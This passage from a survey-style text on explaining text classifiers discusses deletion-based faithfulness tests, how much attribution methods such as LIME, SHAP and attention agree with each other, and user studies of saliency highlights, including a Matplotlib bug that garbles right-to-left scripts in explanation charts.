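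Soft deletion can favor methods that assign higher scores, a flaw Huang and Chan (2026) describe in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. For example, two methods might rank three tokens in the same order, but one scores them 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and the other 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The sufficiency test keeps an average of 80% of the text for the first method and 20% for the second. The first method is likely to look more faithful simply because more of the text remains.

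Huang and Chan correct for this by raising each method's numbers to a power chosen so that all methods have the same average. For an average of 0.5, the power would be about 3.3 for the first method and 0.42 for the second. They then repeat the test at different averages. In experiments with Llama and Mistral models, their own gradient-based method did well on the corrected comprehensiveness measure, but no method was consistently best on sufficiency. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) reports both ordinary and soft deletion.

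### Results that depend on the model

Edin and colleagues use two linear models to show why comparisons between classifiers can fail. Each model has four features and an output of 1.0. Deleting the largest contribution first gives these results:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0.0 |
| Total drop after each deletion | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 |
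| Average drop | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Both explanations are exact. The second gets a higher figure only because its model relies on fewer features.

The best possible average also depends on how a model combines features. In another pair of examples, it was 0.6 for a model that needs either of two features and 0.925 for one that needs both. Among real classifiers, the highest achievable comprehensiveness on short Yelp reviews was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa classifier and 0.8 for one BERT classifier, so a result of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the first and poor for the second.

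Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each result between the lowest and highest values that any order of deletion could produce:

normalized result = (result − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Both linear models then get a perfect score of 1. Finding the exact limits requires trying every deletion order, and a 20-word text has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them. Edin and colleagues approximate the limits by extending only the most promising partial orders. This took about ten minutes per 512-token text on BERT, and models trained on AG News needed a much wider search.

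Normalizing changed the ranking of classifiers much more than the ranking of explanation methods for one classifier. The rank correlation between the original and normalized results was at least 0.81 on every dataset for methods, but fell as low as 0.25 for classifiers. This supports relying on the comparison between B-cos contributions and LIME on the same classifier, although Edin and colleagues did not test B-cos models.

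Edin and colleagues identify eleven studies that compare results across models and may need re-evaluation. In one of them, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) tried to steer classifiers away from uninformative words. The steered classifiers may have done better in deletion tests only because they relied on fewer words. Edin and colleagues suspect that tests based on label changes have the same weakness as those based on probabilities.

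Other papers have drawn similar conclusions from such comparisons. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) found that deleting LIME's top words affected RoBERTa much less than BERT, and suggested that RoBERTa might be less interpretable. Its figures could not establish this, though it may be true in some cases. Even after normalization, Edin and colleagues' best explanation method scored only 0.44 on a RoBERTa classifier trained on film reviews, compared with 0.75 on a BERT one.

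In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, a training penalty intended to reduce stereotyping worsened sufficiency from 0.129 to 0.160 at a cut-off of 1%, while accuracy changed little. Sufficiency worsened in all five training runs, so the effect is unlikely to be chance. However, this could be because the retrained classifier spread its reliance over more words, not because the explanations became less faithful.

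### Searching for the best deletion order

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend only on how an explanation ranks the tokens, so a program can search for the ranking that scores best. Zhou and Shah did this for a RoBERTa classifier of film review sentences, maximizing comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. Their search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740, compared with 0.682 for LIME, 0.612 for Shapley values, 0.509 for leave-one-out and 0.218 for a random ranking.

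Zhou and Shah ask why anyone should use another explanation method if these measures capture faithfulness. They found no strong evidence for one possible reason, that the search exploits quirks of the measure or the classifier. Their explanations also did well on average on other deletion measures and were competitive in tests with a known cause, which suggests that deletion tests measure something useful.

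However, deletion tests favor some methods over others. Leave-one-out ranks words by the effect of deleting each one alone, so it gets the best possible result on a test that deletes only the top word, as Zhou and Shah prove. LIME also learns from deletions, which probably helps it in these tests. Gradient length had a comprehensiveness of only 0.327, although it was the best method for finding two-token shortcuts in BERT in Bastings and colleagues' experiments. The classifiers and tasks were different, but a likely reason for the low score is that gradient length has no sign, so it can give a high rank to a word that counts against the prediction. Deleting such a word makes the classifier more confident.

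## Comparisons of the word lists that methods produce

Counting the words that two lists share is simpler than scoring each list with a deletion test, which requires running the classifier again. The count shows how much a person's view of a classifier depends on the chosen method. *Many Faces of Feature Importance* (Lai, Cai and Tan, 2019) compared intrinsic and post-hoc lists this way and found that they sometimes differed greatly.

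### Three datasets and five classifiers

Lai and colleagues used 12,000 Yelp reviews, single sentences from film reviews, and 1,200 hotel reviews, some genuine and some faked by paid online workers. The texts averaged 135, 20 and 164 tokens, respectively. The classifiers labelled texts as positive or negative in the first two datasets and as genuine or fake in the third.

Two of the five classifiers were linear support vector machines (SVMs), which resemble logistic regression but return only a label, based on whether the score is above or below zero. The third was XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. The other two were BERT and an LSTM (a recurrent network) with attention.

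| Classifier | Intrinsic importance of a word | Accuracy, Yelp | Accuracy, film sentences | Accuracy, fake reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, squared penalty | Size of its raw weight | 92.3% | 80.8% | 86.3% |
| SVM, absolute-value penalty | Size of its raw weight | 91.5% | 79.2% | 84.4% |
| XGBoost | Average fall in training error when a tree splits on it | 88.8% | 75.9% | 83.4% |
| LSTM | Average attention weight | 93.9% | 82.6% | 88.4% |
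| BERT | Average attention weight in the last layer | 95.5% | 92.2% | 90.9% |

The post-hoc lists came from LIME, run with 1,000 altered versions of each text, and SHAP, a family of methods that estimate Shapley values. Every list ranked words by the absolute value of their importance. The longest lists had ten words, or five for the film sentences.

### Overlap in one restaurant review

Lai and colleagues measured overlap with Jaccard similarity:

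similarity = number of words in both lists / number of words in at least one list

In one Yelp review, a customer recommends a burrito restaurant as quick and always fresh. The ten words with the largest SVM weights were "sauce", "seating", "park", "prepared", "even", "always", "can", "fresh", "quick" and "favorite". LIME's list for the same classifier was "the", "dinner", "be", "quick", "and", "even", "you", "always", "fresh" and "favorite". Five words are in both lists and 15 are in at least one, so the similarity is 5/15, or 0.33. Other pairs of lists for this review give:

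| Lists compared | Shared words | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost: intrinsic and LIME | 9 | 0.82 |
| LSTM: intrinsic and LIME | 5 | 0.33 |
| BERT: intrinsic and LIME | 1 | 0.05 |
| SVM and XGBoost: both intrinsic | 6 | 0.43 |
| SVM and XGBoost: both LIME | 7 | 0.54 |
| SVM and BERT: both intrinsic | 1 | 0.05 |
| SVM and BERT: both LIME | 3 | 0.18 |

The review contains 57 different tokens, so two random lists of ten would share fewer than two words on average, a similarity of about 0.10. The lists from BERT's attention weights and LIME share only the word "enough", which is no better than chance.

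### Results across the datasets

With any of the three methods, the SVM and XGBoost lists resembled each other more than they resembled the lists for the neural classifiers. When Lai and colleagues compared only the top one or two words for film sentences, the intrinsic lists of XGBoost and the LSTM overlapped less than random lists did. Post-hoc lists for different classifiers tended to be more alike than intrinsic ones, especially with LIME. Lai and colleagues think this is because LIME depends only on a classifier's predictions, not on how it works.

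When the researchers compared methods on the same classifier, the word lists generally agreed least for the LSTM and BERT. LIME and SHAP did not agree more with each other than with the intrinsic lists, though the researchers had expected them to because both describe the output as a sum of word effects. Most pairs of methods still produced lists that overlapped more than random lists, but SHAP's lists for BERT sometimes didn't.

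They also expected different methods to agree on the most important word or two, even if they disagreed further down. But similarity was not much higher for very short lists, and on film sentences it mostly rose as the lists grew. Some of that rise is due to chance. In a sentence of 20 different words, two randomly chosen top words match 5% of the time, while two random lists of five have an average similarity of about 0.15.

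Similarity generally fell as texts got longer, partly because the similarity expected by chance drops from 0.15 to about 0.07 in a sentence of 40 different words. However, agreement between LIME and SHAP sometimes rose slightly with length.

The word lists for two classifiers weren't always more similar when the classifiers gave a text the same label. On fake reviews, the lists for the SVM and the LSTM were no more similar when the labels matched, whichever method produced the lists. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) found something similar for tabular data. Across 24 datasets, SHAP rankings for pairs of models that made the same predictions had a rank correlation below 0.5 in 35.4% of comparisons. Each ranking may still be faithful to its own model.

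### Parts of speech

Lai and colleagues also checked which parts of speech the lists contained. Adjectives were more important for judging sentiment than for detecting fake reviews. In detecting fake reviews, pronouns were not consistently important, although earlier research had linked them to deception, and the LSTM's attention gave nouns more weight. Determiners such as "the" and "a" were always under-represented among important words. The mix of parts of speech was usually closer to that of the full texts in lists from post-hoc methods than in lists from intrinsic ones, with some exceptions for the LSTM and BERT.

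The burrito review fits this pattern. "The" is the most frequent word in the review, but it appears in only one of the eight intrinsic and LIME lists that Lai and colleagues print for it. The lists do include other function words, though, among them conjunctions, prepositions, auxiliaries and pronouns ("and", "to", "at", "can", "you" and "me"). Function words make up half of each of XGBoost's two lists. A list with few determiners can therefore still fail to look sensible.

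### How the design may have affected the lists

LIME can produce very similar word lists for two classifiers that work differently. It fits the same linear form to both, so it can miss a difference such as whether "not" matters only beside "good".

The intrinsic measures (a raw weight, an average attention weight and XGBoost's average fall in error) also leave out how often a word occurs in the review, whereas LIME's coefficients tend to be larger for frequent words. This could explain why "the", which occurs four times, is in LIME's list for the SVM but not in the intrinsic one. It could also explain two of the general findings. The same words are frequent whichever classifier is used, so favouring them would make the lists for different classifiers more alike and bring their mix of parts of speech closer to that of ordinary text. Comparing LIME with contributions instead of raw weights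 would test this, but Lai and colleagues didn't do so.

SHAP scores frequent words differently from LIME. For a linear model, SHAP values can equal the centred contributions, which are usually small for words like "the". The two methods can therefore produce different word lists even when both are computed correctly.

XGBoost's intrinsic importance is also limited because, like a raw weight, it gives a word the same score in every text. It therefore describes the whole model, whereas LIME describes one prediction. *GRANITE* (2026) points out that such global and local explanations describe fundamentally different aspects of a model, and that researchers usually compare only explanations of the same kind.

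The most serious problem is that LIME needs probabilities, but the SVM returns only labels, so Lai and colleagues gave LIME 0.999 for one label and 0.001 for the other. These values show whether a deletion changed the label, but not how far it moved the SVM's score. Suppose an SVM has a constant of −3 and a review contains three words that contribute to its score: "fresh" (+5), "quick" (+1.5) and "always" (+1). The label is positive if and only if "fresh" is present. LIME would give "fresh" a coefficient of about 1 and the other two about 0 if it used the labels, but it could recover all three contributions from the score.

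In a ten-word list, LIME would have to fill the remaining places with words whose coefficients were mostly sampling noise. These words would lower the overlap with the intrinsic list and bring the mix of parts of speech in LIME's list closer to that of ordinary text. The similarity of 0.33 for the SVM is therefore weak evidence that LIME misrepresents linear classifiers. LIME did well on sparse logistic regression in Ribeiro and colleagues' 2016 experiment.

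### Later comparisons of methods

A second study, *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten et al., 2021), gives some support to the finding that methods agree less on attention-based models. It compared LIME, four gradient-based methods and attention on five language datasets, measuring agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares the order of all the tokens rather than the top few. Excluding attention and pairs of methods that approximate each other, the average τ was 0.43 for an LSTM-type network and 0.11 for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Both models used attention, so the difference seems to come from DistilBERT's more complex architecture.

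Low values of τ can exaggerate the disagreement a person would notice. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), several methods highlighted roughly the same words in a film review sentence, yet τ averaged only 0.01. If two methods agree perfectly on the top three tokens of a 20-token text and order the other 17 at random, τ averages only about 0.28, because 136 of the 190 pairs of tokens are drawn from those 17.

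Measures based on top words can also show strong disagreement. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six post-hoc methods on an LSTM that classified news stories. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the top 11 words were in the same position in both lists. Two closely related gradient methods shared 61% of their top words when order was ignored, a Jaccard similarity of about 0.44.

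Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Most judged disagreement by the top words, their order and their signs. All but one thought that the numbers different methods assign to words were not comparable.

Methods can also disagree because they prefer different kinds of words. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, compared six methods on DistilBERT, used to predict whether one sentence followed from another. Punctuation made up about 10% of the top four tokens for three gradient-based methods, but not for LIME or SHAP, whose choices were closer to people's. Nearly every example had two full stops, so Kamp and colleagues doubt that the classifier used them as evidence. They suggest that some methods find the right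 part of the sentence but not the right token. Consistent with this, agreement rose when they compared phrases instead of tokens, though some of the rise may be due to chance, since their texts averaged 24.4 tokens but only 15.3 phrases.

Agreement between methods also depends on how many words are compared. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) reports that overlap generally rises as the lists approach the length of the sentence. Setting the number for each text according to how many tokens stand out increased agreement between methods.

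Agreement is sometimes high. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.8 between LIME and SHAP scores on Banking77, a collection of customers' questions to a bank. In *PLEX* (2025), a method that doesn't alter the text chose the same top word as LIME nearly 80% of the time on an emotion detection task. Overlap fell to 55% for the top two words and about 50% for the top three. Lai and colleagues had expected this kind of decline but did not find it.

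Explanation methods still disagree on recent models. In *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026) compared the top 20 tokens from five methods on a successor to BERT. Jaccard similarity averaged 0.27 overall and 0.31 between LIME and SHAP. It was lowest, at 0.17, in the vague category of general conditions, which the classifier recognized only 6% of the time. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues conclude that methods agree more when a classifier is more certain. But they compared lists for only one abstract in each of five categories, so the difference could come from the particular texts.

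### When methods should disagree

Neely and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using agreement to grade explanations. Two methods can agree because they make the same mistake, and several different rankings can be equally faithful. Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, give an example of the second case. Their imaginary classifier returns 0.9 if a review contains "very good". Otherwise it returns 0.7 for "nice", 0.6 for "good" and 0 if it finds none of these. For "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", three exact methods give different answers:

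| Method | good | nice | very |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Fall in output after deleting only this word | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Smallest set of words that keeps the output at 0.9 | included | left out | included |

"Nice" ranks second by Shapley value because the classifier relies on it in versions of the review without "very good". It makes no difference to the output for the full review, so the other two methods leave it out. Leaving it out is right for explaining this output, but anyone planning to edit the review needs to know that "nice" would keep the output at 0.7 if "very" or "good" were removed.

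Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that such differences are unavoidable when the classifier isn't linear. Eight popular methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and several based on gradients, all fit a linear model to the classifier, but over different sets of altered inputs, and no single linear model can fit a nonlinear classifier well on every such set. If the classifier is linear, Han and colleagues expect a good method to be able to recover it, so disagreement is more suspicious.

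When words are correlated, explanation methods can legitimately differ in the importance they assign to each word, even for a linear classifier. Suppose "customer" and "service" always occur together, but only "customer" has a nonzero weight. A method that removes each word independently gives "service" no importance. A method that infers missing words from the remaining ones gives both words equal importance, because the presence of either word implies the other.

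*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) asked language models to decide whether two records described the same thing, name the most important features, and suggest changes that would reverse the decision. ChatGPT-5 and Llama-3.1 seldom suggested changing the features they had named as important, while Claude-4.6 was more consistent. Low overlap could be a sign of unfaithfulness, but the most important feature isn't always the easiest one to change.

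*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends that researchers check whether both methods explain the same output and use the same units, such as words or parts of words, before treating a disagreement as real. It also recommends comparing how each method represents a missing word and repeating sampled explanations with more samples, since LIME's lists can vary between runs. Lai and colleagues' comparison for the SVM fails the first check because the raw weights describe the score, while LIME received only the labels.

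The survey's further claim, that disagreement between methods with different settings reflects the settings and not the model, is too strict. The three methods in the table would agree about a classifier that only added up word counts, except where words cancel out or contribute nothing. Their disagreement about "nice" therefore reveals that the classifier has a fallback, which none of the three answers shows by itself.

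## Studies with readers

When explanation methods list different words for the same prediction, studies with people can show which list is more useful. In some studies, people rate how clear an explanation is. In others, they predict a classifier's output or edit a text to change that output. An explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, and none of them measures faithfulness directly.

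### Ratings of clarity

Wang and colleagues asked five students of computer science or computational linguistics to rate explanations of 50 short texts, half from HateXplain and half from AG News. For each text, the students saw the prediction and, in random order, the B-cos contributions and three post-hoc explanations. Green marked the words that supported the prediction, and red marked those that counted against it. The students rated each explanation from 1 to 5 for interpretability (how easily they could understand the model's reasoning from it) and for agreement (how closely it matched the reasoning a person would use). The B-cos contributions scored significantly higher on both scales, even after correction for multiple comparisons.

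Agreement with an explanation measures its plausibility. The interpretability scale is closer to readability, but its top mark was for explanations "highlighting only the most relevant words". Raters can judge relevance only by their own idea of what matters, so this scale partly measures plausibility too. Like the purity measure, it penalizes an explanation that correctly highlights stop words the model relies on.

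A bigger problem is that the rival explanations described a different model, the ordinary BERT classifier. Wang and colleagues used only texts that both classifiers labelled the same way, but two classifiers can reach the same label from different words. In one of their examples, a sampling estimate of Shapley values gives the most importance to the marker that BERT adds at the end of a text. If BERT relied on that marker, the explanation was right, and a low rating would point to a flaw in BERT, not in the method. Asking readers to rate post-hoc explanations of the B-cos classifier itself would have separated the effect of the method from that of the model, as the deletion tests did. The posts were also under 25 tokens long and the news stories under 40, so the ratings are weak evidence about longer texts.

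*Explainable AI for Text Classification* (Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues, 2024) compared post-hoc methods using automatic measures and user studies. People found global explanations, which describe the whole classifier, more satisfying and trustworthy than explanations of single predictions, but less practical.

### Predicting the output from highlighted words

People who understand a classifier should be able to predict what it will do. *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) tested this in 2017 with a small neural network that classified film reviews as positive or negative and newsgroup posts as Christian or atheist. Crowdworkers saw each text with 10 or 20 words highlighted and guessed the network's label, which was sometimes wrong. They made 8,100 guesses about the reviews and 7,200 about the posts, and rated their confidence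 from 1 to 5.

| Method that chose the words | Correct guesses, reviews | Correct guesses, posts | Confidence, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 52.2% | 61.6% | 3.40 |
| LIME, 500 versions | 79.8% | 74.0% | 3.56 |
| LIME, 5,000 versions | 85.1% | 76.1% | 3.67 |
| Leave-one-out | 86.8% | 74.4% | 3.69 |
| Gradient | 85.1% | 79.0% | 3.70 |

On film reviews, all the methods helped people far more than random highlights did. But people's confidence hardly differed between the two, so those who saw random words didn't seem to realize how little they had learned about the network.

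Nguyen also replaced some of the gradient method's top ten words with random ones. Replacing two words lowered the share of correct guesses about reviews from about 86% to 80%, and replacing eight lowered it to 65%. The average drop in probability after deleting the listed words also shrank, from 0.26 to 0.04. Deletion scores therefore track people's performance when the explanations differ greatly.

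For individual texts, the relationship was much weaker. Nguyen describes the correlations between deletion scores and the share of workers who guessed correctly as moderate, but on film reviews they were only 0.15 to 0.37. They were highest for reviews the network had misclassified, where people couldn't succeed just by judging the review themselves. For one group of correctly classified newsgroup posts, the correlation was −0.16, so better deletion scores tended to go with fewer correct guesses. In a regression for the film reviews, the deletion score, the network's confidence and the type of prediction (such as a false positive) together accounted for only 13% of the variation in workers' success.

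One reason is that a word can be important to the classifier without suggesting to a person which label the classifier chose. In one email from the atheism group, the highlighted words included "thank", "mail", "question" and "seminary", all more common in the Christian group, and the network confidently chose that label. Workers recognized that the email was about atheism, so they wrongly guessed that the network had chosen atheism. In a film review that the network wrongly labelled positive, the highlights included "quentin" and "clint", names it had learned to associate with praise. These lists may have been faithful, but the workers didn't know which label each word supported. Nguyen suggests also showing the words that count against the prediction, or how often each word occurs in each class.

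### Predicting the output without the answer in view

Nguyen's highlights marked words that supported the predicted label, so they could reveal that label. If a review's highlights are "funniest" and "hilarious", people can guess "positive" without learning anything about how the network treats other reviews.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed two tests of whether explanations help people predict a model's output. In the forward test, people studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They next studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, people saw an input, the model's prediction for it and an altered version of the input. They predicted the output for the altered version, first without an explanation of the original prediction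 and then with one. Hase and Bansal balanced the model's correct and incorrect predictions so that guessing the true label would not help.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some worked with a neural classifier of film review sentences, and others with a model that predicted people's income from a table of facts about them. Before seeing explanations, they averaged 62.7% on text and 70.7% on tables. The next table gives the change in percentage points afterwards, combining both tests, with the margin of a 95% confidence interval:

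| Explanation | Text | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 (±9.6) | +11.3 (±8.8) |
| Anchors | +1.7 (±9.4) | +5.0 (±8.6) |
| Most similar training example | +3.7 (±9.7) | +1.7 (±10.1) |
| Edits that reverse the prediction | −1.9 (±13.3) | +5.3 (±10.1) |
| All four combined | +3.8 (±11.1) | +0.3 (±10.3) |

No explanation clearly helped with text, but the study was small, and the interval for LIME, about −9 to +11 points, doesn't rule out a useful gain. Hase and Bansal report 20 such changes, grouping the same responses by type of data and by type of test. The two statistically significant ones were for LIME on tables and for similar examples in the counterfactual test. These positive results also need caution, because we would expect one significant result by chance in 20 independent comparisons.

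LIME may have worked better on tables because every record has the same columns. Someone who learns how the model treats education in one record can apply that to the next, but an important word in one review may not occur in another.

A counterfactual example shows how a list of words can fail as an explanation. The model gave a positive label to a sentence calling a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events". The altered version changed three words, including "bittersweet" to "teary", and received a negative label. LIME's list included all three words, but each had a coefficient below 0.04 in absolute value, while the surrogate model's constant was 0.91, so the list gave no sign that changing these words would reverse the prediction. Anchors gave "bittersweet" as sufficient for a positive label, which did not show what the model would predict without it. Only 7 of 13 responses were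 correct after people saw the explanations.

Participants also rated, on a scale of 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed why the model made its prediction. For text, LIME had the highest average rating, 4.78, compared with 3.86 for Anchors, although the two led to similarly small changes in accuracy. For counterfactual predictions about text, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Because higher ratings may go with slightly better predictions or no improvement, they are a poor substitute for testing whether people understand the model.

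Because such experiments are slow and expensive, some researchers now use language models in place of people. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) did this and found that, among explanations based on importance scores, those that gave whole sentences as evidence improved the language model's predictions most. Rewriting the top-ranked evidence in more fluent prose produced only very small gains. However, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model can bypass the explanation, for instance by working out the likely label from the text. A list of 300 contributions can also tire a human reader but not a language model, so the model's success would be weak evidence that an explanation is readable.

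### Editing reviews to change the output

In a 2021 experiment, Arora and colleagues had 173 crowdworkers predict a classifier's output and try to change it. The classifiers distinguished genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People are right only about 60% of the time on this task, so participants would have few firm ideas about which words mattered, unlike people judging whether a film review is positive. A logistic regression with TF-IDF values scored 87.8%, and BERT scored 89.8%.

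Each participant worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with a test review after every two training reviews. They first guessed the label the classifier had given, then had three minutes to edit the review to make the classifier less confident in that label. They could watch the label's probability change as they typed. The edits had to preserve what the review said about the stay, so participants could change "My husband and I" to "We" but could not invent an unfriendly member of staff.

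During training, most groups also saw highlighted words, which updated after each edit. No participants saw explanations during the test reviews, so any benefit there had to come from what they had learned. Control groups never saw explanations but could still watch the probability change.

One group of participants working with BERT saw highlights from a linear surrogate model. To build it, Arora and colleagues collected about 13,700 more hotel reviews, had BERT label them, and trained a linear classifier to reproduce the labels. The classifier matched BERT's label for 88.2% of the reviews. Another group saw the same highlights and a list of the surrogate's 20 strongest words for each label, which Arora and colleagues call global cue words.

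| Classifier | Explanation during training | Correct guesses | Drop in confidence, training | Drop in confidence, test | Labels reversed, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | None | 53.1% | 8.0 | 5.9 | 15.0% |
| Logistic regression | Its raw weights | 54.5% | 21.3 | 8.9 | 16.0% |
| BERT | None | 57.1% | 10.7 | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4% | 10.2 | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 16.5 | 10.4 | 13.6% |
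| BERT | Surrogate's raw weights | 60.5% | 22.6 | 14.9 | 21.3% |
| BERT | Surrogate's raw weights and cue words | 55.7% | 29.9 | 23.6 | 31.6% |

The drops in confidence are in percentage points. For logistic regression, the raw weights helped participants greatly while they were visible. Without them, participants' advantage over the control group shrank to about 3 points, and they reversed hardly any more labels. Arora and colleagues write that the 3-point difference is statistically significant at p < 0.05, but their table of estimated effects gives 2.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 6.0, and marks it only as p < 0.1. Since the interval includes zero, the evidence that people learned something lasting from the raw weights is suggestive at best.

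LIME's figure on BERT was lower than the figure without explanations (6.1 against 9.2), but the interval for the difference runs from −8.6 to +2.8, so this is not good evidence of harm. Ignored highlights do not explain the lower figure. Participants with LIME chose the first word they replaced from the most strongly highlighted fifth of the review 67% of the time, compared with 47% for participants with the surrogate. But their edits to those words reduced BERT's confidence less than edits to words highlighted by the surrogate or integrated gradients.

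Combining the surrogate's highlights with the cue words gave the clearest benefit, an estimated gain of 14.3 points over the control group, with an interval from 8.7 to 19.9. The surrogate's highlights alone gave an estimated gain of 5.0 points, with an interval that included zero.

The cue words may have helped because a list can give people words to add, while highlights can only mark words already in the review. About 18% of the insertions during the test reviews contained cue words. The surrogate's raw weights are also the same in every review, so what people learn from one review applies to the next, whereas LIME's coefficient for a word can change with the surrounding text. People in Cesarini and colleagues' study found global explanations less practical, but a global list was the most useful explanation for this task.

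The result doesn't show that post-hoc explanations are more useful than intrinsic ones. No group received a list of the logistic regression's own strongest words, which would have been an intrinsic explanation and might have worked just as well. The result also doesn't show that the surrogate was faithful to BERT. The two gave different labels to about 12% of the reviews, which is the kind of error Rudin objects to. An editor who needs a few words that usually work can tolerate those errors better than someone who wants to know why BERT flagged a particular review.

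None of the explanations measurably improved people's ability to predict either classifier's output. Arora and colleagues consider this a stronger negative result than earlier ones because participants could test their ideas on the model and the study included a linear classifier. However, the percentages combine guesses on all 30 reviews, including early guesses made before participants had seen many explanations, which would dilute any improvement that came with practice.

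Predicting a classifier's label is also harder than editing a text to reduce the classifier's confidence. Editing requires knowing only a few influential words, but to predict the label, people have to weigh all the words against one another. Arora and colleagues cite another 2021 study in which people could predict the output of a linear model of property values with two features but not with eight. A hotel review can easily have a hundred words, so participants had little chance of adding up the contributions in their heads, even though every highlighted weight was exact.

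### How people misread highlights

People can also misread an explanation that directly shows how important each word is. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 English review sentences in which deeper red meant greater importance. They asked the workers to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. The importance values were random, which let the researchers separate the effect of the colour from the effects of the word itself.

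Colour had by far the largest effect on how important people rated a word, but word length also mattered. Ratings rose with length up to about eight characters, then fell. Schuff and colleagues suggest that ratings rose because a longer word has a larger coloured area. A highlighted "the" would therefore tend to look less important than "terrific" in the same shade. People also gave higher ratings to strongly positive or negative words, apparently because they mixed their own view of what mattered with the importance shown by the colour. One participant gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7, unsure why it would be important "even though the AI coded it as red color".

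Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model, then with 60 new participants and real importance scores from integrated gradients on English reviews. Word length affected ratings in all three studies. Word position affected them only in the German study, and emotional tone only in the first English study. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) confirmed the word-length effect with longer Wikipedia texts, using both random and SHAP values.

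These biases could make readers notice common words and punctuation less, since these are mostly short and rarely look important. A list that wrongly includes "the" would then seem better than it is, but a developer could miss a classifier's real reliance on an article or a full stop. Some participants also treated very faint highlights as no colour at all, so a display could include hundreds of small contributions and still leave readers thinking that only a few words counted.

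In their third study, Schuff and colleagues replaced the colours with bar charts that gave every word the same space for its bar. This removed the effect of word length, but not most of the other biases. They also adjusted the colours to cancel out the errors they expected people to make. The adjustment stopped ratings from drifting during the session, but it introduced a different distortion related to word length.

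The display can thus reduce the value of a correct explanation. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter* (2026) sets out a way to test how much correctness itself matters to people, using time series instead of text. Participants learn to predict a simulated classifier's output from heatmaps that overlap by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% with the part of the series that determines it. Each person sees only one level of correctness, and the display is the same for everyone, so it can't explain differences between the groups. Nguyen's experiment with randomly replaced words is the closest equivalent for text, and there too people could see the highlights while they guessed.

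### Displays in right-to-left scripts

Plotting software can make the words in an explanation unreadable in some languages. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* examines LIME and SHAP charts for logistic regression classifiers of offensive posts in Arabic, Persian, Hebrew and Urdu, all written from right to left. The plotting library Matplotlib drew the letters in the wrong order. In Arabic, Persian and Urdu, it also separated letters that should join. These errors did not affect the importance values.

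To measure the damage, the study used text-recognition software to read 200 words per language from the charts. The character error rate is the number of corrections needed to recover a word, divided by the word's length, so 0 is perfect:

| Language | Matplotlib 3.10.8 | Common workaround, 3.10.8 | Matplotlib 3.11.0 | Common workaround, 3.11.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.839 |
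| Persian | 0.838 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.815 |
| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.131 | 0.147 | 0.838 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.344 | 0.981 |

Many developers had used a workaround that reshapes and reorders the letters before plotting. It failed for Urdu because it substitutes characters that the Urdu font doesn't contain. Matplotlib 3.11.0, released in June 2026, fixed most of the original problem but broke the workaround. The new version reverses letters that the workaround has already reversed, so charts that were readable become unreadable, without any error message.

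The study's own software, SHAP-RTL, gave low error rates with both versions of Matplotlib, except for Urdu, where the rate was 0.361. Even a larger, correctly drawn Urdu label had an error rate of 0.374, so the remaining errors probably come from the text-recognition software. However, SHAP-RTL draws each label as an image, which screen readers can't read, and the charts still run from left to right.

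No people took part in these measurements. A Hebrew speaker might be able to read reversed letters that text-recognition software cannot, and a correctly drawn word could still be hard to find in a crowded chart. The fault is in the plotting library, so it would equally affect a chart of a linear classifier's exact contributions.
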